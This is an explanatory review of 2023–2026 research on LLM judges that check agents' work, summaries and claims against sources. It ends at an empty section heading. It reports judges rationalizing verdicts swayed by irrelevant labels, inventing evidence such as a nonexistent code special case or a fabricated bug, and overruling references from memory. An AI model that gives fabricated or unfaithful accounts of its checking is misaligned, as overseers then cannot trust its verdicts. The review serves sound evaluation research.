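Judges can invent requirements as well as flaws. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check whether an AI agent has completed a task in a web browser. Before scoring the agent's work, an LLM writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Early versions often contained "phantom criteria", requirements that the user never stated and that the task did not need.

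In one example, the user asked for a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9, and the judge marked the task as failed. The agent scored 5 out of 6 and passed under an improved rubric that left out the three invented requirements.

A rubric can also be too lenient. When a single model call both wrote the rubric and scored the work, the model tended to choose criteria that matched what the agent had already done. Rosset and colleagues now have the model write the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the agent's work. They attribute roughly half of their judge's gain in agreement with people to better rubrics, but they don't report how often phantom criteria occurred.

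Their study also shows how much a judge's reasons can influence people. Human annotators first assessed 106 tasks on their own, then looked at the judge's verdict and reasoning. They changed 34 of their assessments of whether the agent had succeeded, and 33 of those changes moved toward the judge's verdict. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the judge had found failures the annotators missed. One annotator, for example, had given an agent credit for listing the services at a UPS pickup point because they sounded normal, then realized that none of the screenshots showed them. A persuasive but false reason might also have changed the annotators' minds, but the study did not test deliberately false reasons.

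### The same summaries under different labels

A judge may also reach its verdict for one reason and then give a different one in its explanation, which researchers call rationalization. The real reason is hard to observe, so in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed something that should not matter and checked whether the verdict and the explanation changed.

They built a collection of 1,000 summaries and used five open-weight judges, all small models from 2023 and 2024. Each judge compared two summaries of the same document, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained its choice. In the main test, the same LLM had written both summaries with nearly the same content. The texts stayed fixed while the labels changed:

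- **Hidden:** the judge saw no labels.
- **True:** the labels credited summary 1 to an LLM and summary 2 to a traditional summarization program.
- **Swapped:** the labels traded places.
- **Irrelevant:** the summaries carried official-looking badges with no useful information.

The "true" labels are called that because a traditional program did write the second summary in other pairs in the collection. In the main test, the label on summary 2 was false.

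To measure how labels affected verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues compared verdicts given with the labels shown and hidden, then calculated how much of the total shift went toward the summary that the labels favored. For explanations, they looked only at cases where the verdict stayed the same. One measure, explanation drift, runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the most change possible). Another is the share of explanations that are closer in meaning to a description of the favored label than to one of the other label.

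The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1 when given a simple prompt. No judge declared a tie with this prompt.

| Judge | Hidden | True | Swapped | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

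Labels clearly changed the verdicts, but the judges do not seem to have acted on the labels' content. They still leaned toward summary 1 after the labels were swapped, whereas a simple preference for the LLM label would have reversed their choices. The paper is inconsistent about this result. Its main text treats summary 2 as the one favored by swapped labels and reports almost no effect, while its appendix says the labels strongly influenced the same verdicts.

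In another test, the judges saw the swapped labels first and the true ones afterward, and they changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. The content of the labels doesn't easily explain these changes either, because Mistral-7B had always chosen summary 1 under both sets when it saw them separately. The correction itself may have prompted the judges to change their verdicts.

The results for rationales are weaker than the paper suggests. The judges apparently rewrote their explanations almost completely even though their verdicts had not changed, with explanation drift between 0.75 and 0.81. But under the paper's formula, scores this high mean that the two explanations were closer to opposite than to unrelated, which would be strange for two explanations of the same choice. The paper also doesn't compare these results with the effect of a harmless change to the prompt, which might have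 altered the wording too.

The explanations did not clearly reflect the favored label either. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations resembled that label's description, compared with 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's and at most 10% for each of the other three judges. These shares are all below half, so more explanations resembled the other label's description. The experiment gives good evidence that irrelevant information can change a verdict, but much less evidence that judges then write rationales to match that information.

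### Recording evidence before the verdict

If judges write reasons to fit their verdicts, one remedy is to make them write the reasons first. Tapwal and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the simpler one, the judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before it decided. With labels hidden, the judges now declared a tie in 71% to 84% of cases. That was reasonable, since two people who compared a sample of 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But when the judges saw the true labels, they declared ties in only 8% to 22% of cases and mostly chose summary 1, so considering the criteria first had not stopped the labels from influencing them.

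The other method, Proof-Before-Preference, is stricter:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes or refers to the exact passages that support them. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The system locks the notes, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion using only those notes.
3. The scores determine the verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

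With labels hidden, this method produced ties in 82% to 94% of cases, and no set of labels changed any judge's rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. When the true labels followed the swapped ones, the judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. Padding a summary with redundant text or giving it a more confident tone also swayed them less.

These results show that labels influenced the judges less, but not that the judges based their verdicts more on the texts. A judge that called every pair a tie without reading it would not be influenced by labels at all. A fairer test would include pairs in which one summary is clearly better. The collection contains such pairs, in which the judges nearly always preferred the LLM's summary to the traditional program's, but the paper doesn't report separate results for Proof-Before-Preference on them.

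Tapwal and colleagues also did not check whether the quoted passages existed or supported the notes. A judge can put an invented quotation in its notes, and locking the notes would preserve it. The prompt also showed the labels while the judge was writing its notes, so the labels could have influenced which evidence it selected.

### Too little checking and mistaken checking

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks more closely at what judges do before they get a verdict wrong. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Sometimes the judge sees only the solution, and sometimes it also reads the proposer's defense. In a debate, it also reads the response of a critic, who may agree or disagree with the proposer. Hidden tests or the puzzle's known answer then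 show whether the judge was right. As with proofs, this is a related task with no source to compare against.

Claude Opus classified how the judges had reached their verdicts, based on their responses. No person checked its labels, so the rates are approximate. Judges who accepted a wrong solution had usually checked too little. In 89% to 100% of the wrong acceptances on puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and tested the solution against it instead of against the puzzle. On programming problems, two of the three judges took shortcuts in 92% to 100% of their wrong acceptances, most often by repeating the proposer's claims as if they were checks.

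When the judge rejected a correct solution, by contrast, it argued its way to that verdict in 67% to 100% of cases, for example by working out a slightly wrong rule for a puzzle and applying it carefully. The contrast is probably less sharp than these figures suggest, because Claude Opus could put any constructed explanation for a wrong verdict in this category.

The error counts support the same distinction without relying on Claude Opus's labels. Claude Opus 4.5 judged puzzle solutions from Claude Opus 4.6 in three settings:

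| What the judge saw | Wrong acceptances, share of all cases | Wrong rejections, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Solution and proposer's defense | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| Full debate with a critic | 18.5% | 0.8% |

When the judge had to work out the rule alone, it often got the rule wrong and rejected good solutions. The proposer's defense gave it a rule to follow, which nearly eliminated wrong rejections but led it to accept more bad solutions. The critic's objections brought wrong acceptances back down.

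Some judges reached correct verdicts with little checking of their own. When only the proposer argued, gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts that Claude Opus reviewed. In full debates that share fell to 31%, so most of its correct verdicts there relied on what the other models had said. Its overall error rate barely changed between the two settings, from 18.1% to 16.9%.

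A judge can also invent a rationale full of detailed working. In one case, gpt-oss-20B judged a program that printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct answer was 1. The critic had pointed out that this input would fail. The judge replied with a table of test results and wrote in one row that the program handles zero as a special case and prints 1. The code contains no such special case, but the judge accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99.

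In the opposite case, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had approved. Its stated reason was a bug that would corrupt the last item in a list, but the line just above the supposed bug prevents that. The judge then traced the program's output for one example twice and got two different results, both wrong.

Critics also invented flaws, objecting to a correct solution in 3.0% to 10.7% of all programming cases, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% of puzzle cases. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does is easy to believe if the reader doesn't run it, whereas a false rule for a puzzle soon conflicts with the examples.

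Qwen3.5-35B invented the bug under a prompt that allowed it to reject a program only if it could name an input that fails and trace the wrong output. Elasky and colleagues suspect that this requirement encouraged the judge to make up a counterexample. The requirement also made the rationale easier to test, since running the program on the example would have shown that it gives the correct output.

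## Misreading what a source entails

A judge can quote a source accurately and still be wrong about what follows from it. In the drug trial example, the judge treated "fell" as if it meant "significantly reduced".

### The test and its three answers

To test a claim for entailment, a judge assumes that everything in the source is true. It then asks whether the claim could still be false, and whether it could still be true. The two answers determine the label:

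| Could the claim still be false? | Could it still be true? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Entailed |
| Yes | No | Contradicted |
| Yes | Yes | Neutral |

A source that states that a drug did not reduce deaths entails the claim that the drug failed to lower mortality and contradicts the claim that the drug lowered it. The source is neutral on a claim about readmissions.

"Could" is less strict here than in formal logic. A judge may rely on the meanings of words and on very basic knowledge, for instance that a patient who died on Tuesday was not alive on Wednesday. It must not correct the source, even where the source is wrong.

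Contradicted and neutral claims both count as hallucinated, so a judge that confuses these two labels still flags the claim.

### Common misreadings

Each row below pairs a source with a claim that it does not entail. The examples are hypothetical.

| Misreading | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shared topic taken for support | The trial enrolled patients with heart failure. | Regulators have approved the drug for heart failure. |
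| Part taken for the whole | The drug reduced readmissions. | The drug reduced readmissions and deaths. |
| Lost negation | The drug did not reduce deaths. | The drug reduced deaths. |
| Lost hedge | The drug may reduce readmissions. | The drug reduces readmissions. |
| Widened scope | The drug reduced readmissions in patients over 65. | The drug reduced readmissions in adults. |
| Wrong number or date | Readmissions fell from 18% to 15%. | Readmissions fell from 18% to 13%. |
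| Correlation read as cause | Patients who slept longer had fewer readmissions. | Longer sleep prevents readmissions. |

Only the lost negation and the wrong number contradict the source. The other five claims go beyond the source without contradicting it, so a judge that checks only for contradictions will pass them.

### Which misreadings researchers have measured

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested how seven judges respond to changes in scope and hedging. The judges assessed whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and the researchers recorded whether small edits to the claims changed the verdicts. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others widened a claim's scope, for example by extending a result to a broader population, or stated the claim more confidently, for example by removing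 a hedge. Human annotators decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict.

The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and set the verdict cut-offs themselves, which let them compare judges that were about equally steady under changes of style. At these cut-offs, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the style edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. All seven reacted more often to edits that widened scope than to edits that strengthened commitment, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that a judge overlooked the edit, since the score may have dropped without crossing the cut-off.

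The same study suggests that the common instruction to be accurate can make matters worse. Earlier research had found that models overgeneralize more when given this instruction. Chen and colleagues argue that it makes a model narrow its claims but also state them more firmly, because hedges and conditions look like uncertainty. If they are right, asking a writer model for accuracy produces more of the overstatements that judges are less likely to notice.

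Larger changes to a claim are easier to catch, with one exception. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, planted errors of known types in summaries of news and encyclopedia articles and asked judges to name the type of each error. Their main accuracy figures count a judge as wrong if it notices an error but misnames it. For false acceptance, the relevant number is how often the judge found no error at all:

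| Planted error | Cases | Passed by GPT-4o | Passed by DeepSeek-V3.2 | Passed by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation, or a forecast stated as fact | 85 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong person, thing or term | 21 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong time, place or number | 29 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong pronoun, or two sentences wrongly merged | 64 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Reversed order or cause | 30 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Added detail | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

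The three judges caught nearly every wrong time, place or number, but they passed between 11 and 18 of the 30 reversed links. In one example, Disney announced delays to its films right after a Hollywood labor dispute ended, and the altered claim keeps both events but puts the announcement first.

Bai and colleagues trained two small judges on 15,660 examples built in the same way, and each wrongly accepted only one of the 30 reversed links. The skill carried over poorly to FRANK, a collection of real summaries with human labels, where the trained judges correctly named this type of error in only 14.5% and 16.7% of cases. The other judges did so in 7.4% of cases or fewer.

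Forecasts stated as fact are a kind of lost hedge, and the judges passed few wrong-relation errors, the group that includes them. This may be compatible with the finding that judges often fail to react when a claim is stated more firmly. Changing "the company forecast growth" to "the company grew" replaces one event with another, whereas a claim with "may" deleted is still about the same event. Bai and colleagues also don't report forecasts separately from other wrong relations.

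Judges can also be too strict about numbers. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), two judges checked claims written from statistical tables. The claims could include minor rounding to sound natural, but Llama 3.3 often called claims with any rounding false until the researchers changed the prompt. Rounding also accounted for most of the claims that the other judge, Qwen3, called false.

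None of these tests isolates lost negation or correlation read as cause, so both are only illustrations of how judges might err. Zhang and colleagues found that some clinical answers went beyond their quotations by turning an association into a cause. The models that wrote the answers made those errors, and the study doesn't show how often a judge would pass them. Researchers have seen judges take a part for the whole but haven't counted how often. The evidence on shared topics includes the wrong-page legal test and a broader study of how judges react to shared words.

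### Shared words and disagreement between judges

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five judges on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 collections of claims, source documents and human labels. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models, which are smaller and trained to check claims against documents. All five are now old, so the patterns in their errors are more useful than their scores.

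For each claim, the researchers calculated the share of its two-word sequences that also appear in the source. Unsupported claims with high overlap were the hardest to detect, and the judges caught only about half of them in summarization and long-form question answering. The judges also wrongly flagged many supported claims with low overlap. They were therefore partly measuring how closely a claim copied the source's wording, which puts a writer model that paraphrases well at a disadvantage to one that copies a sentence and changes a single important word.

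Judges with similar scores also made different mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo and the largest MiniCheck model had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. But Godbole and Jia found that on five of 14 datasets (they had split one of the original 11 into four), both judges flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them had flagged. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialist questions, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. The MiniCheck model had nearly the reverse results and the same balanced accuracy.

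The choice of judge can therefore change how unreliable a writer model appears. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo and one of the smaller MiniCheck models had the same balanced accuracy. But when Godbole and Jia used each judge to estimate how much the writer models could still improve, the estimate was 12.3 points too low with GPT-4 Turbo and 11.2 points too high with the MiniCheck model.

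### True claims in a misleading order

Some errors come from the procedure around the judge, such as splitting a text into claims, which can remove context that a statement needs. Suppose an answer says, "Critics raised two objections. The drug was too expensive, and it harmed the liver." A splitter may produce the claim "The drug harmed the liver", which no longer shows that this was only an objection. If the source only reports what the critics argued, the judge will flag a claim that the answer never made.

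Splitting a summary into separate claims can also hide an error. A source might report that two patients died during a trial, both in car accidents. Each claim in the summary "Patients took the drug for six months. Two of them died" is true, but together they suggest that the drug was to blame.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a benchmark, MontageLie, to test this weakness. It contains 1,303 television transcripts and literary texts with correct summaries. An LLM split each summary into events, the researchers shuffled the events, and the LLM wrote a new summary that presented them in the false order. In one example, Mike was violent toward Amy, and she later left him and went out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, which makes it look like the cause of the violence.

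The researchers controlled how far each summary departed from the true order:

share out of order = pairs of events in the wrong order ÷ all pairs of events

Five events form 10 pairs, so swapping two neighboring events puts 10% of the pairs out of order. The easiest level had 80–90% of pairs out of order and the hardest had 5–15%. Human annotators read 200 of the altered summaries and confirmed that nearly all changed the meaning while leaving the individual events intact.

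Each score below is the chance that a judge rates a correct summary above an altered one, averaged over the four levels. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | What it checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Each claim separately | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole summary at once | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | Each claim separately, then the order of events | 65.3% |

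FactScore, DoveScore and the whole-summary judge all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the differences between them come from the method. A newer model might do much better when it reads the whole summary, but it wouldn't help FactScore much, because even a perfect judge would pass every claim when checking each one separately.

DoveScore is the researchers' own remedy. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as "octopuses have three hearts", whose order doesn't matter:

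DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptive facts supported)

Here α is the share of all facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs out of order. A summary with four events and one descriptive fact, all true, but with three of the six event pairs reversed, would score 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6. A judge that checks each fact separately would give it 1. DoveScore gained only about one point over reading the whole summary, and on the hardest level it did slightly worse than the best whole-summary judge.

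MontageLie consists of deliberate deceptions written by an LLM, and Zheng and colleagues don't estimate how often ordinary summaries contain such errors. Splitting summaries into claims can still help with ordinary errors. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two tools that do this, with GPT-4o as the judge, on *FaithBench*, a collection of summaries with errors marked by people. The tools reached balanced accuracies of 62.3% and 61.1%, compared with 56.2% for GPT-4o reading the whole summary with a simple prompt. But on individual sentences, both tools fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers suspect that the tools reach a fair overall verdict while skipping some of the statements that need checking.

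### Support spread over several chunks

Long sources cause a similar problem. If a source doesn't fit into the judge's input, the system cuts it into chunks, scores the claim against each one and keeps the best score. Godbole and Jia write the rule as:

A(d, c) = max over k of A(dₖ, c)

Here d is the source, c is the claim, dₖ is the kth chunk and A is the judge's verdict, 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. The rule works when at least one chunk entails the claim by itself, but fails when the support is spread across several chunks, as it was for the free-trial extension.

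Take the claim "Readmissions fell from 18% to 12% among patients who took the drug", and suppose that the judge must give a probability of at least 0.5 to pass it. The source is a trial report in three chunks, with hypothetical scores:

| Text given to the judge | Relevant content | Probability of support |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | Group A took a placebo and Group B took the drug. | 0.05 |
| Chunk 2 | Side effects were mild. | 0.01 |
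| Chunk 3 | Readmissions in Group B fell from 18% to 12%. | 0.40 |
| Whole report | All of the above | 0.97 |

The highest score for any chunk is 0.40, so the system flags a claim that the report fully supports. The judge made no mistake on any chunk, because chunk 3 never explains who was in Group B. A better judge would give even lower scores, since no single chunk is enough to support the claim. Adding the scores together wouldn't help either, because they total only 0.46.

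Keeping the best score can cause false acceptances too. A judge that wrongly passes an unsupported claim on 2% of chunks, independently, would pass it on at least one of 20 chunks about 33% of the time. The rule also doesn't account for contradictions. If one chunk supports a claim and a later chunk corrects it, the best score comes from the outdated chunk.

Godbole and Jia measured the effect and found that false alarms were the larger problem. They ran the largest MiniCheck model on full documents and again on chunks of 500 tokens (units of text, often parts of words). With chunks, the model passed claims about 6% less often, wrongly flagging more supported claims but also catching more unsupported ones.

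To find the claims most at risk, they compared each claim's word overlap with the whole document to its overlap with the best-matching chunk. A gap between the two means no single chunk contains all the matching words. Among claims with such a gap, chunking changed more than 10% of verdicts from supported to unsupported on eight of 11 datasets. Among claims without one, the rate was below 10% on nine of 11. Changes from unsupported to supported stayed below 5%.

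### Fragments accepted and requirements added

Newer judges still mistake partial support for full support. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 cases. In each case, a judge read either a long research report or the record of a coding agent's work and decided whether it met one requirement from a rubric. The task resembles an entailment test, with the report or record as the source and "this requirement was met" as the claim.

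The researchers read leading models' wrong verdicts and compared the models' reasons with those of human annotators. They found two main failures. In partial satisfaction, the judge treats a fragment of evidence as meeting the whole requirement. In requirement expansion, it demands something the rubric doesn't ask for, such as particular wording. Rosset and colleagues' judges invented requirements while writing a rubric, whereas these judges added requirements to rubrics that people had written. The paper doesn't report how common either failure was.

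A judge can pass a response for correct behavior that doesn't meet the requirement being checked. In a simplified case, a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant's hidden instructions forbid this and also forbid mentioning the rule. The assistant refuses, but names the rule in its refusal. The requirement is that the assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge passes the response because the assistant refused to reveal the key, even though naming the rule violated the requirement.

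The same model could be strict on one task and lenient on another. On coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini accepted partial reasoning and near-matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting.

Telling judges to be strict didn't reliably help. On part of the coding cases, an instruction to pass only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An instruction to accept equivalent wording lowered the scores of five of the six models tested.

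Peng and colleagues stress that different judges make different errors. Among the three leading models, the average overlap between their errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. But the errors probably coincide more than chance would explain. If two judges each erred independently on 7% of cases, both would be wrong on only about 4% of the cases that either got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports stronger overlap on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. When a specialized judge model was wrong there, three LLM judges repeated its verdict 55.8% of the time, against 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. A second judge can therefore catch some misreadings, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the judges' errors were independent.

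### Cases without an agreed answer

Some apparent errors may be reasonable readings. If a source says a train was 2 hours and 45 minutes late, people may disagree about whether "almost 3 hours" is a hallucination. Bao and colleagues label this case "questionable". They label a claim "benign" if the source clearly doesn't support it but a reader would accept it from common sense, reasoning or general knowledge, such as when a summary gives President Biden's first name and the passage doesn't. They label the remaining hallucinations "unwanted".

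Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, applied these labels to 750 summaries. Their agreement was 0.749 for separating unwanted hallucinations from faithful text, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Adding the benign label lowered it to 0.679, and adding the questionable label, with benign cases counted as faithful, lowered it to 0.582. These figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences, and agreement before that was sometimes as low as 0.

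Clearer instructions reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. Peng and colleagues discarded ambiguous requirements and gave their annotators detailed rules, such as failing a report that covers the right topic but omits a required qualifier. Two groups working independently still disagreed on about 10% of the labels.

Raters can disagree even about whether one statement correctly negates another. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to check whether negated versions of questions reversed the whole original statement without otherwise changing its meaning. It rejected 16.9% of them, and 84% of the rejected versions used the word "never". Rejecting these is strict but defensible, because "the drug never works" is a stronger claim than "the drug does not work". In a sample of 240 questions, the raters were unanimous on only 77.1%.

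A yes-or-no benchmark has to label each of these cases as either faithful or hallucinated. Bao and colleagues counted questionable claims as hallucinated and benign ones as faithful, so a judge that accepts "almost 3 hours" is marked wrong even though many people would read the source the same way. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that some of the errors they attribute to judges may come from ambiguous or mistaken human labels.

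Disputed cases don't explain most of the misses in FaithBench, however. For nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as faithful. Some of those may have been disputed, since each summary received the most severe label that any annotator chose. But the annotators agreed most when distinguishing unwanted hallucinations from faithful text.

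## Judges that rely on something other than the source

Instead of the source, a judge can base its verdict on what it learned in training, its own answer, or a record supplied alongside the source. The verdict is often right anyway, because supported claims are usually true and records are usually correct. To detect the problem, researchers need cases in which the source disagrees with whatever the judge used instead.

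### Grading against a false reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such cases for question answering, where a judge compares an answer with a benchmark's reference answer. The reference takes the place of the source, and the judge should grade against it even if it is wrong. One question asks how many University of California schools there are in the United States. The original reference is 10, but the researchers swapped it for 126. The judge should then pass an answer of 126 and fail an answer of 10.

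The test used about 3,450 questions from four public collections, each with its original reference answer and a swapped one. Some swaps kept the same kind of answer, such as a number for a number, while others changed it, such as a city for a person. Each judge graded two answers, one matching each reference, first against the original reference and then against the swapped one. Only one answer matched each time, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

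Thirteen models served as judges, three from OpenAI and ten open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. All of them lost accuracy when the reference changed. The table shows results for NQ-Open, a collection of general-knowledge questions.

| Judge | Same kind of answer, original → swapped | Different kind of answer, original → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5% → 59.3% | 89.0% → 40.0% |
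| GPT-5 | 98.4% → 95.7% | 89.3% → 77.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% → 64.2% | 87.0% → 29.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.5% → 69.7% | 94.6% → 40.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.7% → 91.5% | 92.7% → 66.1% |

GPT-4o wrongly rejected most answers that matched the swapped reference. It accepted only 26.8% of them when the replacement was of the same kind as the original, and 5.7% when the kind had changed. GPT-5 accepted nearly all the matching answers, but it also accepted some true answers that did not match the reference: 7.4% after a same-kind swap and 41.5% after a change of kind. In a hallucination check, GPT-4o would therefore raise false alarms, while GPT-5 would miss some hallucinations. The 41.5% figure probably overstates the influence of memory, since GPT-5 also made more mistakes with the original references in that test.

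Further tests suggest that memory is the cause. When the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference, almost all of the loss disappeared, so the judges could follow a wrong reference if it matched their own answer. Swapping in a famous person's name did more damage than swapping in an obscure one. The loss was also smaller for facts that change quickly. This is somewhat reassuring, because a correct source is most likely to contradict a model's memory when the facts have changed since its training.

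Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. The table gives the accuracy it lost on NQ-Open, in percentage points, when the reference changed.

| Prompt | Same kind of answer | Different kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 49.0 |
| Use only the reference | 22.5 | 36.6 |
| Reason step by step | 40.3 | 66.8 |
| Majority of five verdicts | 38.6 | 49.8 |
| Step by step, majority of five | 42.7 | 83.8 |

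Telling the judge to use only the reference helped on all four collections but left a large loss. Step-by-step reasoning increased the loss in seven of eight tests. The researchers read 100 responses in which this reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the judge had explicitly overruled the reference in all of them. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the swapped reference was "to preserve slavery". The judge rejected the answer that matched it because the reference did not fit the story.

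A person might also suspect a mistake in a reference like that, and the judge had no way to report one. But GPT-4o lost 37 points even when the swaps kept the same kind of answer. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, so it is less clear how far the result applies to longer sources. In the earlier experiment with deliberately false data, a judge's faithfulness ratings barely fell, perhaps because the judge had a full set of data to compare with the text instead of a single wrong answer.

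### Conclusions the model already believed

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same tendency in older models and called it attestation bias. A model with this bias is more likely to accept an inference if the conclusion is attested, meaning that it probably appeared in the model's training data.

Researchers took pairs of short sentences and replaced the first sentence's verb phrase at random. In one altered pair, the first sentence is "George Bush resided in Texas" and the second is "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The second sentence is true, but the first doesn't entail it. They also showed each model the second sentence alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown.

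When GPT-3.5 considered the conclusion true, it accepted the altered inference 41.3% of the time, compared with 18.8% otherwise, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for Meta's LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for Google's PaLM-540B. Some acceptances were correct, because about 10% of the random replacements happened to entail the conclusion. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%, and did not reduce the bias.

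The bias could also make a judge flag supported claims because they sound unfamiliar. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference stays valid if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of valid inferences with the original names, but only 55.3% with other well-known names of the same type.

McKenna and colleagues also found that models use a shortcut based on how common words are. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore guess that an inference is valid when the first sentence uses rarer words than the conclusion. With names hidden, the three models accepted false inferences 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the words fit this pattern as when they did not.

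The same group at the University of Edinburgh continued to treat attestation bias as a problem in later work. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tried to exploit the bias by having a model rewrite the first sentence into similar statements that the model is likely to know, then combining its verdicts on the new inferences. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduced the bias by training models further on counterfactual examples, where remembered facts don't help.

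### True additions to a summary

A judge that relies on memory is most likely to miss hallucinations that are true but absent from the source. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,336 news summaries. They left about a third unaltered and added a short description of a person, place or organization, either true or false, to each of the rest. For a summary that mentioned Belfast, a true addition was "a city of the United Kingdom" and a false one was "a city in America", neither of which was in the article.

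The judge had to decide both whether the summary was faithful and whether it was factual, and it needed both answers right to score.

| Judge and prompt | Unaltered | True addition | False addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple | 50.6% | 40.5% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 73.4% | 21.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, simple | 76.0% | 18.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step by step | 84.0% | 12.6% | 91.0% |

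Both judges identified most false additions but did badly on true ones. A false addition goes beyond the article and also conflicts with the judge's background knowledge, so a judge could catch it without reading the article closely. A benchmark in which every hallucination is also false therefore can't show whether a judge uses the source.

Judges can also reject a true addition as untrue. In one example, a summary called Scotland the "home nation of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o correctly labeled the summary unfaithful but wrongly labeled it untrue. When it reasoned step by step, it described the phrase as "factual but irrelevant to the core details" and wrongly labeled the summary faithful.

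Qi and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors under the step-by-step prompt. In 19 of them, GPT-4o rated the summary free of hallucination because it either relied on its own knowledge or assumed the added phrase came from the article. If those errors are typical, it rated roughly half of all true additions as faithful.

Another method separated the two questions. The judge split the summary into claims and looked up evidence for each one in both the article and a separate collection of facts. This corrected 9 of the 19 errors, and a version that searched the article first and then looked for whatever was missing corrected 11. But the collection of facts came from GPT-4o itself, and 3 of the 50 entries the researchers checked contained errors.

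Many readers wouldn't mind a true detail about Scotland that isn't in the source, and Bao and colleagues' annotators might have called it benign. Such additions matter more when the source is supposed to be the only authority. A judge that passes a claim because it matches its training data will also pass a claim that has become false since that data was collected.

### Answers that the judge worked out first

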